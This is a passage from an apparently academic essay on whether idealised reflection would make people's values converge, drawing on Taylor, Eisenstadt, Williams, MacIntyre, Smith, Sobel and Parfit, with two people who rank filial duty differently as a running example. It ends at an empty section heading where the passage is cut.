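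Business is also where we might most expect competition to leave one form dominant. Taylor and Lee accept that firms watch and borrow from one another, but they deny that this must lead to a single form, because different forms do well in different circumstances. Their claim is empirical and could be wrong. If one kind of firm could outsell the rest in nearly every trade, its rivals would have to copy it or shrink.

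Taylor and Lee's fullest example of the mechanism comes from within the West. Before their revolution, American colonists defended their rights by appealing to an "ancient constitution", a body of law that had supposedly been in force for longer than anyone could remember. That law already gave elected assemblies a role and required their consent to taxes. To arrive at rule by the people, the colonists had to treat elections as the only source of legitimate power and see the voters as founding a state. They already agreed that some kind of assembly should write a constitution, and Massachusetts convened one in 1779.

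The French revolutionaries also believed in rule by the people, but they had no agreed idea of what the people would do to rule. Anyone who claimed to speak for the people could face a well-supported rival who claimed the same. In 1793 activists from the Paris sections, the city's local assemblies, forced a purge of the national Convention in the people's name. The two countries converged on a principle of legitimacy but differed in what Taylor and Lee call the social imaginary, the picture of their society that ordinary people carry in stories, images and rituals more than in theories. France eventually settled into elected government, though, so this difference was partly one of timing.

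### The pull towards sameness

Taylor and Lee also recognize that modern societies grow more alike in some ways. From one point of view, they say, modernity is a wave that floods one traditional culture after another, and any workable theory has to explain both what makes societies more alike and what makes them differ. They reject the simple claim that institutions converge while cultures diverge, since institutions often differ too.

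The pull can affect values as well as institutions. If every industrial economy needs workers who will move for a job, then every industrial society has some reason to approve of people who leave home. Ruth's neighbours may come to forgive a daughter for going abroad, and later be proud of her. Taylor and Lee expect "profound changes" in earlier ways of life, so their view allows for Ruth's sense of duty to change. They predict only that whatever replaces it will be shaped by what came before.

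They add that a distinct way of being modern is not good just because it is distinct. If families in Ruth's country adapted by sending all their sons to the city and keeping all their daughters at home, this new difference would have grown out of an old one, but Ruth could still object to it.

### One modernity or several?

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt gave a similar view its usual name, "multiple modernities". In the opening essay of *Multiple Modernities*, a 2000 special issue of the journal *Dædalus*, he argued against theorists of the 1950s who expected industrial societies to converge on the European pattern. He granted that most modernising societies went through similar changes in family life, schooling, cities and the economy, and even became more individualistic, but he argued that they organised these things in very different ways.

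Eisenstadt regards the new patterns as distinctively modern, even in movements that attack modernity, and not just as continuations of old traditions. They all involve an awareness that people could arrange the social order differently. This awareness doesn't bring agreement by itself, because people who see their inherited order as one possibility among several can argue over which to choose. In Eisenstadt's account, liberals, communists and fascists all did so.

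India is one of the better-documented cases. According to Fourie, Kaviraj argues that the order of events mattered there because Indians had an established democracy before they had much industry. Farmers therefore had unusual lobbying power, and Indian politics put the equality of groups ahead of the equality of individuals. Indians and Britons both vote in competitive elections, but they may disagree about whether those elections are supposed to make groups or individuals equal.

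Schmidt thinks that these theorists have mistaken variations for separate kinds. To speak of modernities in the plural, he argues, one has to show that modern societies differ greatly. He asks whether Japan really differs from Spain more than Denmark or Greece does, and whether it has more in common with premodern Japan than with present-day Canada. He prefers the term "varieties of modernity", modelled on research into varieties of capitalism. Scholars in that field group Germany with Japan and contrast them with Britain and the United States, so their classification splits the West.

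Schmidt also suspects that a poor choice of comparison can make a country look unique. One study contrasted Japan with English-speaking countries and found the Japanese unusually reluctant to accept the concept of brain death. He points out that the German public had very similar reservations.

Schmidt's most damaging suggestion is that some cultural differences exist only because some societies change later than others. Individualism became a mass phenomenon in Germany only from the 1960s, and Europeans' everyday morality used to be more community-minded. What people call "Asian values" may therefore resemble an earlier European morality. In East Asia, more women now work for pay, divorce rates are rising and two-generation households are becoming the norm. Schmidt takes these as signs that family life there is changing in a familiar direction, and he says filial piety is coming under strain.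 If he is right, Ruth ranks her duties roughly as Daniel's grandparents did, and her grandchildren will come to share Daniel's ranking.

The point about Germany and Japan is a problem for anyone who sorts modernities by civilisation. Fourie, who is sympathetic to the approach, complains that its supporters switch between civilisations, states and religions when they say what has its own modernity. But Taylor and Lee say that Atlantic societies also differ from one another, and their mechanism would work as well for a region or a merchant caste as for a civilisation.

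Showing that Japan is closer to Canada than to its own past also does not show that the two countries have converged. If two walkers start 10 miles apart, one due north of the other, and each walks 100 miles east, each ends up 100 miles from where they started and still 10 miles from the other. Schmidt's comparison would group them together, even though they are no closer than before. The modern world could likewise be a single thing, as different from the past as he says, without its societies having converged.

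The suggestion about delays is harder to answer because it concerns whether the distance is shrinking, but changes in how families live don't show directly what people value. In the earlier example, Ruth stayed because her weight of 0.7 on filial duty was above the threshold of 0.6. If pay abroad rises and the cost of staying doubles, the threshold rises to 0.75 and she leaves. A sociologist would record one more daughter who moved away, although Ruth's ranking has not changed. Over a generation or two, people's rankings might well follow their behaviour, but we can't tell from household figures alone whether they have.

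Fourie's position is between the two camps. She treats modernity as a single force that people in different societies creatively adapt, with very different results. That seems the most sensible description, and it is consistent with both Schmidt's view that there is one modernity and the mechanism Taylor and Lee describe. Whether we speak of one modernity or several hardly matters for Ruth and Daniel, because they could both live in varieties of the same one and still give different answers about their parents.

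### What would count against the account

Schmidt treats the question as empirical and allows that careful research might yet favour multiple modernities. To tell lasting difference from delay, researchers would have to compare societies at similar stages of development instead of on the same date. Suppose the share of adults in Daniel's country who would give up a good job to nurse a parent fell from 70 per cent to 20 per cent over fifty years, then levelled off. In Ruth's country, the share starts to fall from 70 per cent forty years later. If it also settles at 20 per cent, with the job and the parent's needs held the same, that would count heavily against the new-differences account. If it levels off at 45 per cent and stays there for generations, delay becomes a poor explanation.

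Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how finely to describe each society. Schmidt (2008), in *What's wrong with the concept of multiple modernities?*, argues that whether we observe convergence or diversity may depend more on our methods than on the facts. Every society looks after its old people, but no two do it in quite the same way, so people on either side can support their view by choosing how much detail to include. Anyone interested in extrapolated values has a reason to choose one level of detail, because the differences that matter are those that would change what people do.

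Taylor and Lee say that new differences come from old ones, so lasting differences alone would not prove them right. A tradition as large as China's contains something that resembles almost any outcome, so finding a precedent for a practice after the fact proves very little. Their account would be doubtful if a society's inheritance did not help predict how it adapts. Schmidt asks whether East Asian welfare systems rely on families because of deep cultural dispositions or because of factors such as weak labour movements and the stage of development. He observes that several continental European systems were quite similar until recently, which the cultural explanation does not easily account for. If the strength of unions predicted who looks after elderly people and religious or philosophical inheritance did not, societies might go on differing, but not for the reason Taylor and Lee give.

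The claim about copying needs the same kind of test. Researchers would have to sort reforms into copies, patchwork and adaptations before learning which ones succeeded, perhaps by comparing the first laws and training manuals with their foreign models. If close copies lasted as long and worked as well as adaptations, societies could modernise without drawing on their own traditions, and there would be much less reason to expect those traditions to shape the result.

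## Whether reflection can step outside a culture's concepts

If researchers found that societies went on differing for generations, in ways that their traditions helped to predict, they would learn much more about history than about extrapolated values. Conquest, imitation and accident shape history, and idealised reflection is supposed to exclude all three.

In the reign of Augustus, Romans sacrificed animals to Jupiter and watched gladiators fight to the death. Five centuries later their descendants did neither. A few Romans gave up the old religion after reasoning about it, but emperors also converted and banned the sacrifices, and in time most children grew up without seeing one. These changes took place over many generations, not through one person's reflection. They therefore don't show whether a Roman of Augustus's day would have kept his values after reflecting on them, and we wouldn't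 know this even if Roman values had never changed.

Agreement reached under pressure is no better as evidence, as the Mormon Church's change of mind about polygamy illustrated. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) imagines Martians threatening to destroy the Earth unless humans settle on one form of ethical life, which they do within a couple of generations. Williams adds that if the Martians could then leave, and people continued to live that way stably and with full awareness, it would have proved a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps only one of several.

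This objection weakens the case for both predictions. The modern liberal values of most people in Rome today cannot show that an Augustan senator would have reached those values through reflection, and Taylor and Lee's cases of Japan and Indonesia cannot show that he would have stayed recognisably Roman. A defender of the new-differences account needs to identify a factor that shaped values in history and would still shape them under ideal conditions.

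The concepts people think with are the best candidate for a cultural difference that would survive ideal reflection. Even a person who reflects in perfect safety has to describe her choices in terms she learned from someone else.

1. People assess their values with evaluative concepts that they learned in a particular culture.
2. Those concepts partly shape the values that people are assessing.
3. Correcting errors and adding facts does not give people concepts that belong to no culture.
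4. Therefore, people who start with different concepts may still differ after reflection, although none of them has made a mistake.

If this is right, people would keep reworking their own tradition's resources even without a rival power at the border. The conclusion is only that they "may" differ, and whether they do depends largely on how strongly their concepts constrain them.

### Putting a value into words

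Taylor defends the second step in his essay *What Is Human Agency?* He argues that people trying to say what matters to them start with something half-formed, and that putting it into words partly settles what it is. Someone who learns a richer vocabulary for emotions often comes to have a richer emotional life, as well as better descriptions of the emotions they already had.

Suppose Ruth feels uneasy whenever she thinks about the job abroad. If she decides the feeling is shame at her ingratitude, she will start to notice what her mother gave up for her, and the unease may grow into a sense of debt. If she decides she is afraid of gossip, she will probably try to get over the fear. Daniel feels restless in his parents' house. His friends call this needing to find his own way, and after a few years of thinking of it that way, he has a value he would defend. Ruth's aunts would have called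 the same restlessness selfishness, and a boy who grew up with them might have learned to be embarrassed by it.

Taylor thinks people can misdescribe their feelings. If Ruth's unease disappears whenever the neighbours go on holiday, "ingratitude" is the wrong word for it. Reflection could therefore rule out some descriptions, but more than one may fit everything she feels and does.

Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, contrasts a moral goal with his wish for a strawberry ice cream after lunch. If he stops wanting the ice cream, nothing has gone wrong, but if Ruth stopped caring about her mother, she would think she had become a worse person. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, and Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats it as Taylor's central concept. Ruth judges whether a change in her values is an improvement partly by those same values. The formula that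 gave her a weight of 0.7 on filial duty leaves this out, because it treats duty and freedom as two things she wants in different amounts.

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values are malleable and gives examples of a single value that could develop in several directions. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Ammann says that if a value could develop in only one way, we might as well say that it was there all along and merely unfolded. A defender of the subtraction account has to say that every value that survives reflection was there all along. The example of the child is not decisive, because the child's choice depends partly on what reduces violence, and idealised reflection would supply the answer. It's harder to think of a fact that would settle whether Daniel had been restless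 or selfish.

### Thick concepts

A thick concept is an evaluative concept with rich descriptive content, and people learn it within a way of life. Williams gives the examples of *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, and *filial piety* is another. *Right* and *good* are thin concepts because they have very little descriptive content.

The facts determine whether a thick concept applies. According to *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, someone who accuses a person of infidelity has to withdraw the charge if the person broke no agreement. Similarly, if people in Ruth's country call a man unfilial for missing his father's operation, they will take it back when they learn that he was on a ship in the middle of the Pacific. But calling him unfilial also implies that he had a reason to be at the operation.

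Philosophers known as prescriptivists think such a concept combines a neutral description with an expression of approval or disapproval. If so, Daniel could keep the description, drop the disapproval, and discuss the case with Ruth in terms they both accept. Williams replies that there may be no such description. Skipping a parent's funeral can be unfilial, and so can paying for a lavish one to impress the neighbours. Someone who did not see why the concept matters to people would struggle to guess that it covers both. Daniel can learn to predict how Ruth's relatives will use the word, but only by imagining what they care about. He would then understand the concept, but he might still never use it to decide anything.

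Williams thinks people can know things by using thick concepts. He imagines a society whose members share such concepts and never question them. They judge that a boy has behaved in a certain way, their judgment is true, and they would have judged differently if he had behaved differently. Their judgment therefore meets the ordinary requirements for knowledge. An outsider who would not use their word can still admit that they are right, much as an adult can admit that a pupil said something true in slang that only pupils may use.

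This is a problem for the subtraction account, because reflection is supposed to remove errors. If Ruth knows that leaving would be unfilial, and Daniel knows that staying would mean giving up his independence, neither has a false belief for reflection to remove.

Williams also considers the view, which he calls objectivist, that people who use a thick concept thereby claim that it is right to live by it. If so, Ruth's relatives have made a large claim about how to live, which they have probably never examined and which could well be false. Williams prefers to treat their judgments as part of a way of living that doesn't imply any answer to whether it is right to live that way, since nobody there has asked. A defender of the subtraction account would have to accept the objectivist view.

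### Why agreement in ethics would need a different explanation

Williams says that human beings might well come to agree about ethics. His claim is about what would explain that agreement.

When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that the world is as they say it is and that this shaped what their inquiries found. Williams connects this with what he calls the absolute conception, a description of the world that investigators very different from us could also reach. Such investigators might have no concept of green, or even of grass, but they could work out the physics of light. A good scientific theory can also help explain how creatures like us discovered it.

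Williams sees no hope of explaining ethical agreement in this way, and he uses a comparison with colour to show why. Scientists can explain why grass looks green to us, and their explanation gives us reason to trust our eyes because it shows how colour vision helps us find our way around the physical world. An anthropologist could likewise explain how the idea of filial piety helps people find their way around Ruth's society, but could explain in the same way how Daniel's ideas help people in his. We would still have to ask which society is better to live in, and we would need ethical ideas to answer.

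A moral realist could reply that Williams has chosen the wrong comparison and, like Huemer, compare moral knowledge with mathematics instead. Williams answers that every consistent piece of mathematics belongs to mathematics, however uninteresting it is, whereas consistent ethical outlooks can conflict with each other. He adds that a realist needs a theory of why the people on the wrong side went wrong, and that we already have too many other explanations of why they believe what they do. His arguments show that a realist needs to offer more than an analogy, but they don't rule out that one ethical outlook is the true one.

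So facts about the world would not force Ruth and Daniel to agree the way they force astronomers to. If their values did converge, we would have to look for the cause in what people need and want.

### How reflection can destroy knowledge

Once people ask whether theirs is a good way to live, they may no longer be able to use some of their old concepts. Suppose Ruth thinks for years about how parents have used the word "unfilial" to keep daughters at home, and can't bring herself to use it any more. Her grandmother could see at once that a cousin's behaviour was unfilial, but Ruth has lost the ability to make such judgments. Williams concludes that in ethics reflection can destroy knowledge. He does not mean that the grandmother's beliefs have become false or were never knowledge. Like the outsider, Ruth can now see that other people know something that she cannot assert herself.

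This may sound incoherent, since anyone who admits that her grandmother knew something seems to know it too. *More on Williams on ethical knowledge and reflection* (Moore, 2023) defends the claim against this charge. The case of school slang suggests how such a defence could go, because someone can admit that a statement made in the slang is true without being in a position to make it herself.

If Williams is right, the definition of idealised reflection contains a tension, because the person who reflects is supposed to gain knowledge, but reflecting may make her lose some that she already had. Williams thinks she gains other things, including knowledge of history and human nature, and he doesn't think anyone should try to stop people reflecting. He says we cannot consciously go back to an unreflective state, and he calls the results of trying to restore one "ludicrous on a small scale and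 hideous on a larger one".

Losing thick concepts could produce a kind of convergence. If Ruth and Daniel both ended up with only thin concepts such as *right* and *good*, they would share a vocabulary. But they would have less guidance in applying it, and would still have to decide how much a parent's claim should count against a career.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that morality is thick from the start, meaning that it is bound up with a particular culture, and that people notice a thin common part when something like tyranny brings them together. He recalls seeing pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and would have been glad to join them, although they might later have built institutions he would not have chosen. Walzer warns against treating the common part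 of morality as the foundation of the rest. On his view, if we removed what is peculiar to Ruth's culture and to Daniel's, we would be left with a short list of demands that both support, such as a ban on murder, rather than a complete morality.

### Reasoning from one outlook to another

People can learn concepts beyond those they grew up with, though the argument so far may suggest otherwise. Williams himself says that separate, self-contained cultures are rare, and that fragments of cultures constantly meet and change one another. People also become fluent in two cultures, and many can say what gets lost between them. This counts against a more extreme view, radical incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* describes as the view that people cannot meaningfully state one tradition's questions and answers in the terms of another.

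The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre agrees that people always reason within some tradition, but thinks they can rationally discover that a rival tradition is better. A tradition falls into crisis when its members can't solve their problems by their own standards. They may then learn a rival tradition from the inside and find that it solves the problems and explains why they were stuck. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes such a conversion as a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

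MacIntyre's model comes from science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they could not explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and they knew this was a problem. Galileo's successors held that steady motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why the Aristotelians had failed to find something pushing the ball.

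For an ethical version, suppose families in Ruth's country have fewer children and parents live longer, until one daughter may have to nurse four old people and neglect her own children, whom her tradition also tells her to care for. Her tradition then has a problem by its own standards, and an outlook that gives part of the work to nurses and brothers might explain why. Daniel's tradition could have a crisis too. If people who left home to live freely found in middle age that they bitterly regretted how their parents died, talk of free choice might not explain what they regretted. The theory allows Ruth and Daniel to learn from each other, but it doesn't guarantee that both traditions will fail or that one will resolve the other's crisis.

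*In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues against critics who think that MacIntyre either contradicts his own view of rationality or relies on the standards of his own tradition, and so does not escape relativism. But even if the article is right, MacIntyre does not expect every pair of traditions to meet in this way. He claims that Confucian and Aristotelian ethics, despite some agreement about the virtues, are ultimately incommensurable because each has its own standards. Sim replies to this claim in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (2009). The Confucian example is close to the case of Ruth, since filial piety is a central Confucian virtue.

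Taylor extends MacIntyre's idea. He thinks people despair of moral argument because they picture it as a contest between two complete systems, which can be settled only by a criterion both sides accept. In practice, he argues, we start from things someone already accepts, or could not deny once she noticed them, and try to show her that the transition from her view to another would be a gain.

The explanation of Galileo's success is one such argument. Another concerns avoiding pain, which people always valued but used to rank below other things. Taylor recalls Michel Foucault's description of the torture and execution of a man in eighteenth-century France. The spectators believed that a terrible crime had disturbed the order of things and that a terrible punishment would restore it. Once people stopped believing in that order, they had less reason to think that anything outweighed the badness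 of pain. This case supports the subtraction account, because much of the change came from losing a false belief about the universe.

Taylor's remaining kind of argument needs no shared standard. For example, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that the family owes him more as the eldest. When someone helps him put this into words, he finds that he doesn't believe it. He can be confident that his new view is better because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Articulation earlier looked like a source of lasting differences, but here it corrects an error.

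Taylor thinks such arguments can sometimes work even on beliefs about honour. He discusses an account of certain Berber tribesmen who may feel obliged to kill a kinswoman if she has lost her honour. If they treat honour as ultimate and dismiss foreigners as depraved, nobody can argue with them. But once they see that other peoples define honour differently, and that honour must be reconciled with what God demands, they can ask what true honour is. Taylor admits that argument alone may not lead people to see their society as one among many. Idealised reflection would at least include that step, because it includes knowing about other societies.

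A person can go further and learn to use a second culture's concepts as her own. Ammann draws on two accounts of how this might happen. L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, such as immersion in a new culture, which change people's values in ways they could not have foreseen. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which someone works towards a value she only partly grasps, as when a person listens to difficult music hoping to come to love it. Daniel could live in Ruth's country for twenty years, at first visiting old people because his hosts expect it, and later because he sees the same value in it that they do.

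### One endpoint or only some comparisons?

These replies show that people can criticise their own concepts and take up new ones, but they don't yet show that everyone who did so would come to agree. Taylor says that an argument for moving from one view to another is comparative. It shows that the second is better than the first, whatever turns out to be true in the end, and leaves open that a third is better still. He quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most anyone can claim is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

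Suppose Ruth begins with the view *R*₁, that daughters must look after their parents, and moves to *R*₂, that sons and daughters share the duty equally. Daniel begins with *D*₁, that grown children owe their parents nothing, and moves to *D*₂, that they owe their parents a good deal but may choose how to give it. Write *A* < *B* when people have good reason to count moving from *A* to *B* as a gain. Taylor's arguments might establish that

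*R*₁ < *R*₂ and *D*₁ < *D*₂,

and still tell us nothing about how *R*₂ compares with *D*₂. If gains add up along a chain, mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order, and it can have more than one highest point. For everyone to reach a single endpoint, each chain of improvements would have to stop somewhere, and any two outlooks would need some outlook that is at least as good as both. Nothing in MacIntyre or Taylor shows that such an outlook always exists.

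Living in both cultures may not give someone a standpoint outside them. After his twenty years, Daniel can see why leaving is unfilial and why staying would mean giving up his independence, but he still has to choose. He may find a better way of combining filial duty and independence than either culture had, but Ruth might make the opposite journey and combine them differently. Williams points out that pieces of knowledge do not always add up to a whole. If a surface looks different colours to two kinds of creature, each can know what colour it sees, but nobody knows that the surface is both colours.

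We also can't identify improvements just by observing which way of life people leave and which they adopt. Williams observes that members of traditional societies can often take up modern life, while modern people cannot go back to living as Bronze Age chiefs or medieval samurai. Taylor also relies on a one-way relation, but he requires that people be able to describe the change as a gain in understanding. If Ruth's country has demolished its large family houses, her children cannot return to the old living arrangements, even if nothing was wrong with those arrangements.

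Taylor thinks that people everywhere share some sense that human beings are especially important, and that a demand for equal respect appeals to them once they can imagine it. Opponents then have to explain why it should not apply, for instance by claiming that women are less capable, and many of their explanations fail. This gives some reason to expect agreement on *R*₂ over *R*₁. But *R*₂ and *D*₂ both treat sons and daughters as equals, so equal respect is not a reason to prefer one to the other.

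The remaining hope is that a better understanding of human nature would show which way of life is best for human beings. Williams thinks this is the only intelligible form of ethical objectivity once people have started to reflect, but he doubts that it would succeed. Every society restrains killing, injury and lying, but the restraints take very different forms. Aristotle's list of virtues also differs a good deal from any list people would draw up now. Williams thinks there are many kinds of human excellence and that no single life has room for all of them. If so, Ruth and Daniel could both learn everything about human needs and find that both of their revised outlooks meet those needs well.

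## Whether ideally informed and coherent people would agree

Even if human nature leaves room for both outlooks, reason might not. Some philosophers have argued that people who knew all the facts and reasoned without mistakes would end up wanting the same things, whatever they wanted at the start. Michael Smith gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

Smith wanted to explain how moral claims can be objective and still move people to act. He accepted David Hume's view that beliefs move people only in combination with desires, so he looked for objectivity in the desires. He proposed that what Ruth has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He used "reason" to mean something that would justify her action, whether or not it moves her. If all fully rational people would want the same thing for someone in her position,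 her reasons would not depend on what she happens to want now.

Smith was fairly confident that fully rational people would converge in this way, and he claimed that nobody has any reasons unless they would converge. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith justifies neither claim.

### What full rationality requires

Smith took most of his definition of a fully rational person from Williams. Such a person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes finding the means to her ends and vividly imagining her options. Smith added that she is not depressed or apathetic, and that she tries to make her desires coherent and unified. None of these conditions specifies a particular goal. If Smith had required a rational person to care about suffering, some convergence would have followed from the definition alone.

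Facts mostly change what people want as a means to something else, but Hubin (1999) points out in *Converging on values* that they can also affect what people want for its own sake. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may learn that they frighten his family, and try to lose the desire. But he does so only because he already cares about his family, so agreement depends mostly on correct deliberation.

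Coherence seems to help people agree in some cases. Hubin imagines two people who care whether their friends flourish but not whether strangers do. Finding no relevant difference between friends and strangers, both come to care about everyone. But he also imagines someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. Her desires would be tidier if she wanted all the berries and no citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake she is making now. It may be just as hard to say what mistake Daniel is making when he ranks a self-chosen life first and still phones his mother every evening.

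Smith's kind of convergence also allows for a good deal of conflict. Sobel notes that if you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires have the same content in the sense Smith intends. Likewise, Ruth and Daniel would converge if each wanted to look after their own parents. In *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, Howard (2024) examines an apparent tension between this agreement in ideal desires and reasons that depend on a person's own point of view, such as those arising from the relationship between parent and child.

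Nobody expects reflection to make everyone prefer beer to wine, but Smith argues that people with different tastes can still agree about what reasons people have, because a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the wine bar.

Sobel uses a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how much agreement this answer still requires. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so he treats his dislike as a matter of taste. He treats his opposition to cruelty as an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Ruth's duty to her parents is an ideal in this sense. Daniel may think living near one's parents is more like a taste, fine for people who enjoy it. For Smith to be right, reflection would have to make them agree about which preferences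 are ideals, and then about the ideals themselves. It would even have to remove ideals that people hold only for themselves. Ruth might think she must stay, given the kind of person she wants to be, without thinking Daniel is irrational or immoral to go.

### Whether reasons presuppose agreement

Smith argues from ordinary disputes that reasons require convergence. If Ruth used "reason" to mean a reason relative to her, and Daniel used it to mean a reason relative to him, he says, they would talk past each other. Sobel replies that they can both talk about Ruth's reasons. On the view Smith opposes, whether Ruth has a reason to stay depends on what she would want after deliberating properly, and Daniel could be wrong about that, just as he could be wrong about what red wine does to the body.

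Smith also argues that without convergence, our reasons would depend on the arbitrary fact that we have the desires we have. Sobel sees nothing wrong with this. If he likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, that gives him a reason to choose it. Smith's claim also has the strange implication that if rational beings failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain.

Smith could fall back on the weaker claim that a particular reason exists only if all rational beings would share the desire behind it. Sobel would still disagree, but his reply about disputes doesn't cover all of them. For example, when Ruth says that grown children owe their parents care, she means Daniel as well as herself. Sobel admits that a view like his probably can't show that any reasons apply to every rational being as such. So Smith may be right that some moral claims are true only if rational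 people would converge, but it doesn't follow that they would, and those claims may be false.

### Whether argument has produced agreement

Smith's main evidence is that moral arguments have tended to produce agreement, including on questions that once seemed deadlocked. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis. Sobel answers that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained factual and logical mistakes or were aimed at people in no position to object, and that some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument.

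Many cases of moral agreement arose among people with the same moral education and vocabulary. If Ruth's aunt convinces her that a cousin has been unfilial, the argument works because they already agree about much else. Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree, and did so for the right reasons. The abolition of slavery is the obvious candidate, but British naval pressure explains some of that agreement.

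*The Moral Problem* requires convergence among all possible rational beings, so even convergence among all humans would not be enough. Sobel remarks that if it were, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. Hubin adds that if humans did converge, it might be because they are human and not because they are rational. That would be a problem for Smith's theory, but not for anyone who only wants to know whether Ruth and Daniel would agree.

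*Convergence Ethics and A Priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect that maximally coherent desires will converge as that maximally coherent a priori beliefs will. People can justify a priori beliefs, such as those in logic, without observation. The comparison is less helpful than it looks. If Ruth thinks a proof is valid and Daniel thinks it isn't, one of them is mistaken, and both have a reason to look for the mistake. But if Ruth wants to stay with her parents and Daniel wants to leave his, both can get what they want, and the difference alone gives neither a reason to suspect a mistake.

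### What Smith thinks now

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls his earlier attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality rests on a kind of contract. Smith could say which of them reasoned from bad premises only if he already knew what ideal reasoners would want, but his argument relied on ideal reasoning to discover that. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreement on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming what ideal reasoners would want.

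Smith has replaced the argument with one about what it is to be an agent, a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. He thinks we can rank agents by how well they do this, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents do what they have reason to do, and would still do it if circumstances changed. An agent's success is fragile if her later self or other people might undermine it. Smith concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities needed to pursue their own desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Beyond this, ideal agents can want very different things, and he says he was wrong to worry about that.

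One may doubt that needing other people's goodwill makes someone a worse agent for lacking goodwill towards them. Ruth succeeds more reliably if her neighbours want to help her, but it isn't obvious that she would be a defective agent if she didn't want to help them. Smith connects the two by including life among other ideal agents in his standard for an ideal agent, but someone who wanted only to be effective could ask why it belongs there.

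If Smith is right, Ruth and Daniel would both want somebody to look after frail old people, and neither would stop the other from choosing. But he concedes that his argument is extremely vague about how much weight to give to helping, not interfering and doing as one likes, and he expects people to settle many of these weights by agreeing on social rules. Two cultures could settle them differently, so a daughter might be expected to do much of the work in one country and little of it in the other.

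### Parfit's ideal conditions

Derek Parfit made his prediction about beliefs instead of desires. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), his Convergence Claim is that people would have similar normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what they ought to do and what they have reason to want, if everyone met these conditions:

1. They knew all the relevant non-normative facts.
2. They used the same normative concepts.
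3. They understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
4. No distorting influence affected them.

Parfit thought agreement would be evidence that people can recognise normative truths, but as a realist, he did not think it would make these beliefs true. If people who met all four conditions still disagreed deeply, it would be hard for any of them to trust their own ability to recognise such truths.

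Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *On What Matters, Volume III* describes how unsettling Parfit found it that philosophers such as Bernard Williams, Gibbard and Sharon Street, who had studied the arguments for decades, disagreed with him. In that volume, Parfit tried to show that some apparent disagreements about metaethics hid underlying agreement. If he succeeded, that would be a small piece of evidence for his claim, although the agreement would be about the nature of morality and not about how to rank duty against freedom.

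The requirement of shared concepts removes disputes that are only verbal. If Ruth uses "a good daughter" to mean a dutiful one and Daniel uses it to mean a happy one, they may not be disagreeing. But thick concepts, such as filial piety, make the requirement more demanding than it looks. If it requires only that Ruth and Daniel can both use thin concepts such as *ought* and *reason*, they already meet it, but they still notice different things when deciding what those words apply to. If it requires them to share their thick concepts too, then Parfit's claim does not cover people who would reflect with different ones, and these people would go on living differently without being a counterexample to it.

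### Distortion without an answer key

A realist could define a distorting influence as anything that leads people away from the truth. People free of such influences would then be almost guaranteed to agree, because they would all be right, but we could not use this to predict whether Ruth and Daniel would agree. To predict that, we have to say which influences distort before we know which answer is correct.

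The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar argument against idealising subjectivism, the view that the attitudes a person would have after idealisation determine what is valuable relative to that person. In his analogy, we check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking. Enoch concludes that anyone who wants to improve a person's desires before consulting them is treating those desires as a guide to what is already valuable.

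Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers by returning to the ice cream example. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between samples so that she doesn't taste toothpaste. This gives her a more accurate idea of each flavour, and nobody has to know in advance which one she will choose. Sobel is defending a view about what is good for a person, but his answer also shows that we can identify some distortions without knowing what someone would choose in their absence.

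Suppose that when her mother is in the room, Ruth thinks she must stay, but when she is alone she is less sure. Daniel says that her mother's presence intimidates her, while Ruth says that it reminds her what is at stake. If being in the room makes Ruth think her mother is weaker than the doctors say, the visit is a distortion by Sobel's standard, because it gives her a false idea of one of her options. If she has the facts right but cares more when she can see her mother's face, his standard doesn't settle whether to trust her judgment in the room or out of it.

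A modest list would include only the influences that people on both sides would count as distorting in their own case. Ruth and Daniel would probably both name threats, bribes and exhaustion. Each might add the other's upbringing, but neither would add their own. If we removed only the influences on this list, the Convergence Claim would be a real prediction, but a less certain one, because the influences most likely to keep Ruth and Daniel from agreeing would remain.

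### People with nothing left to correct

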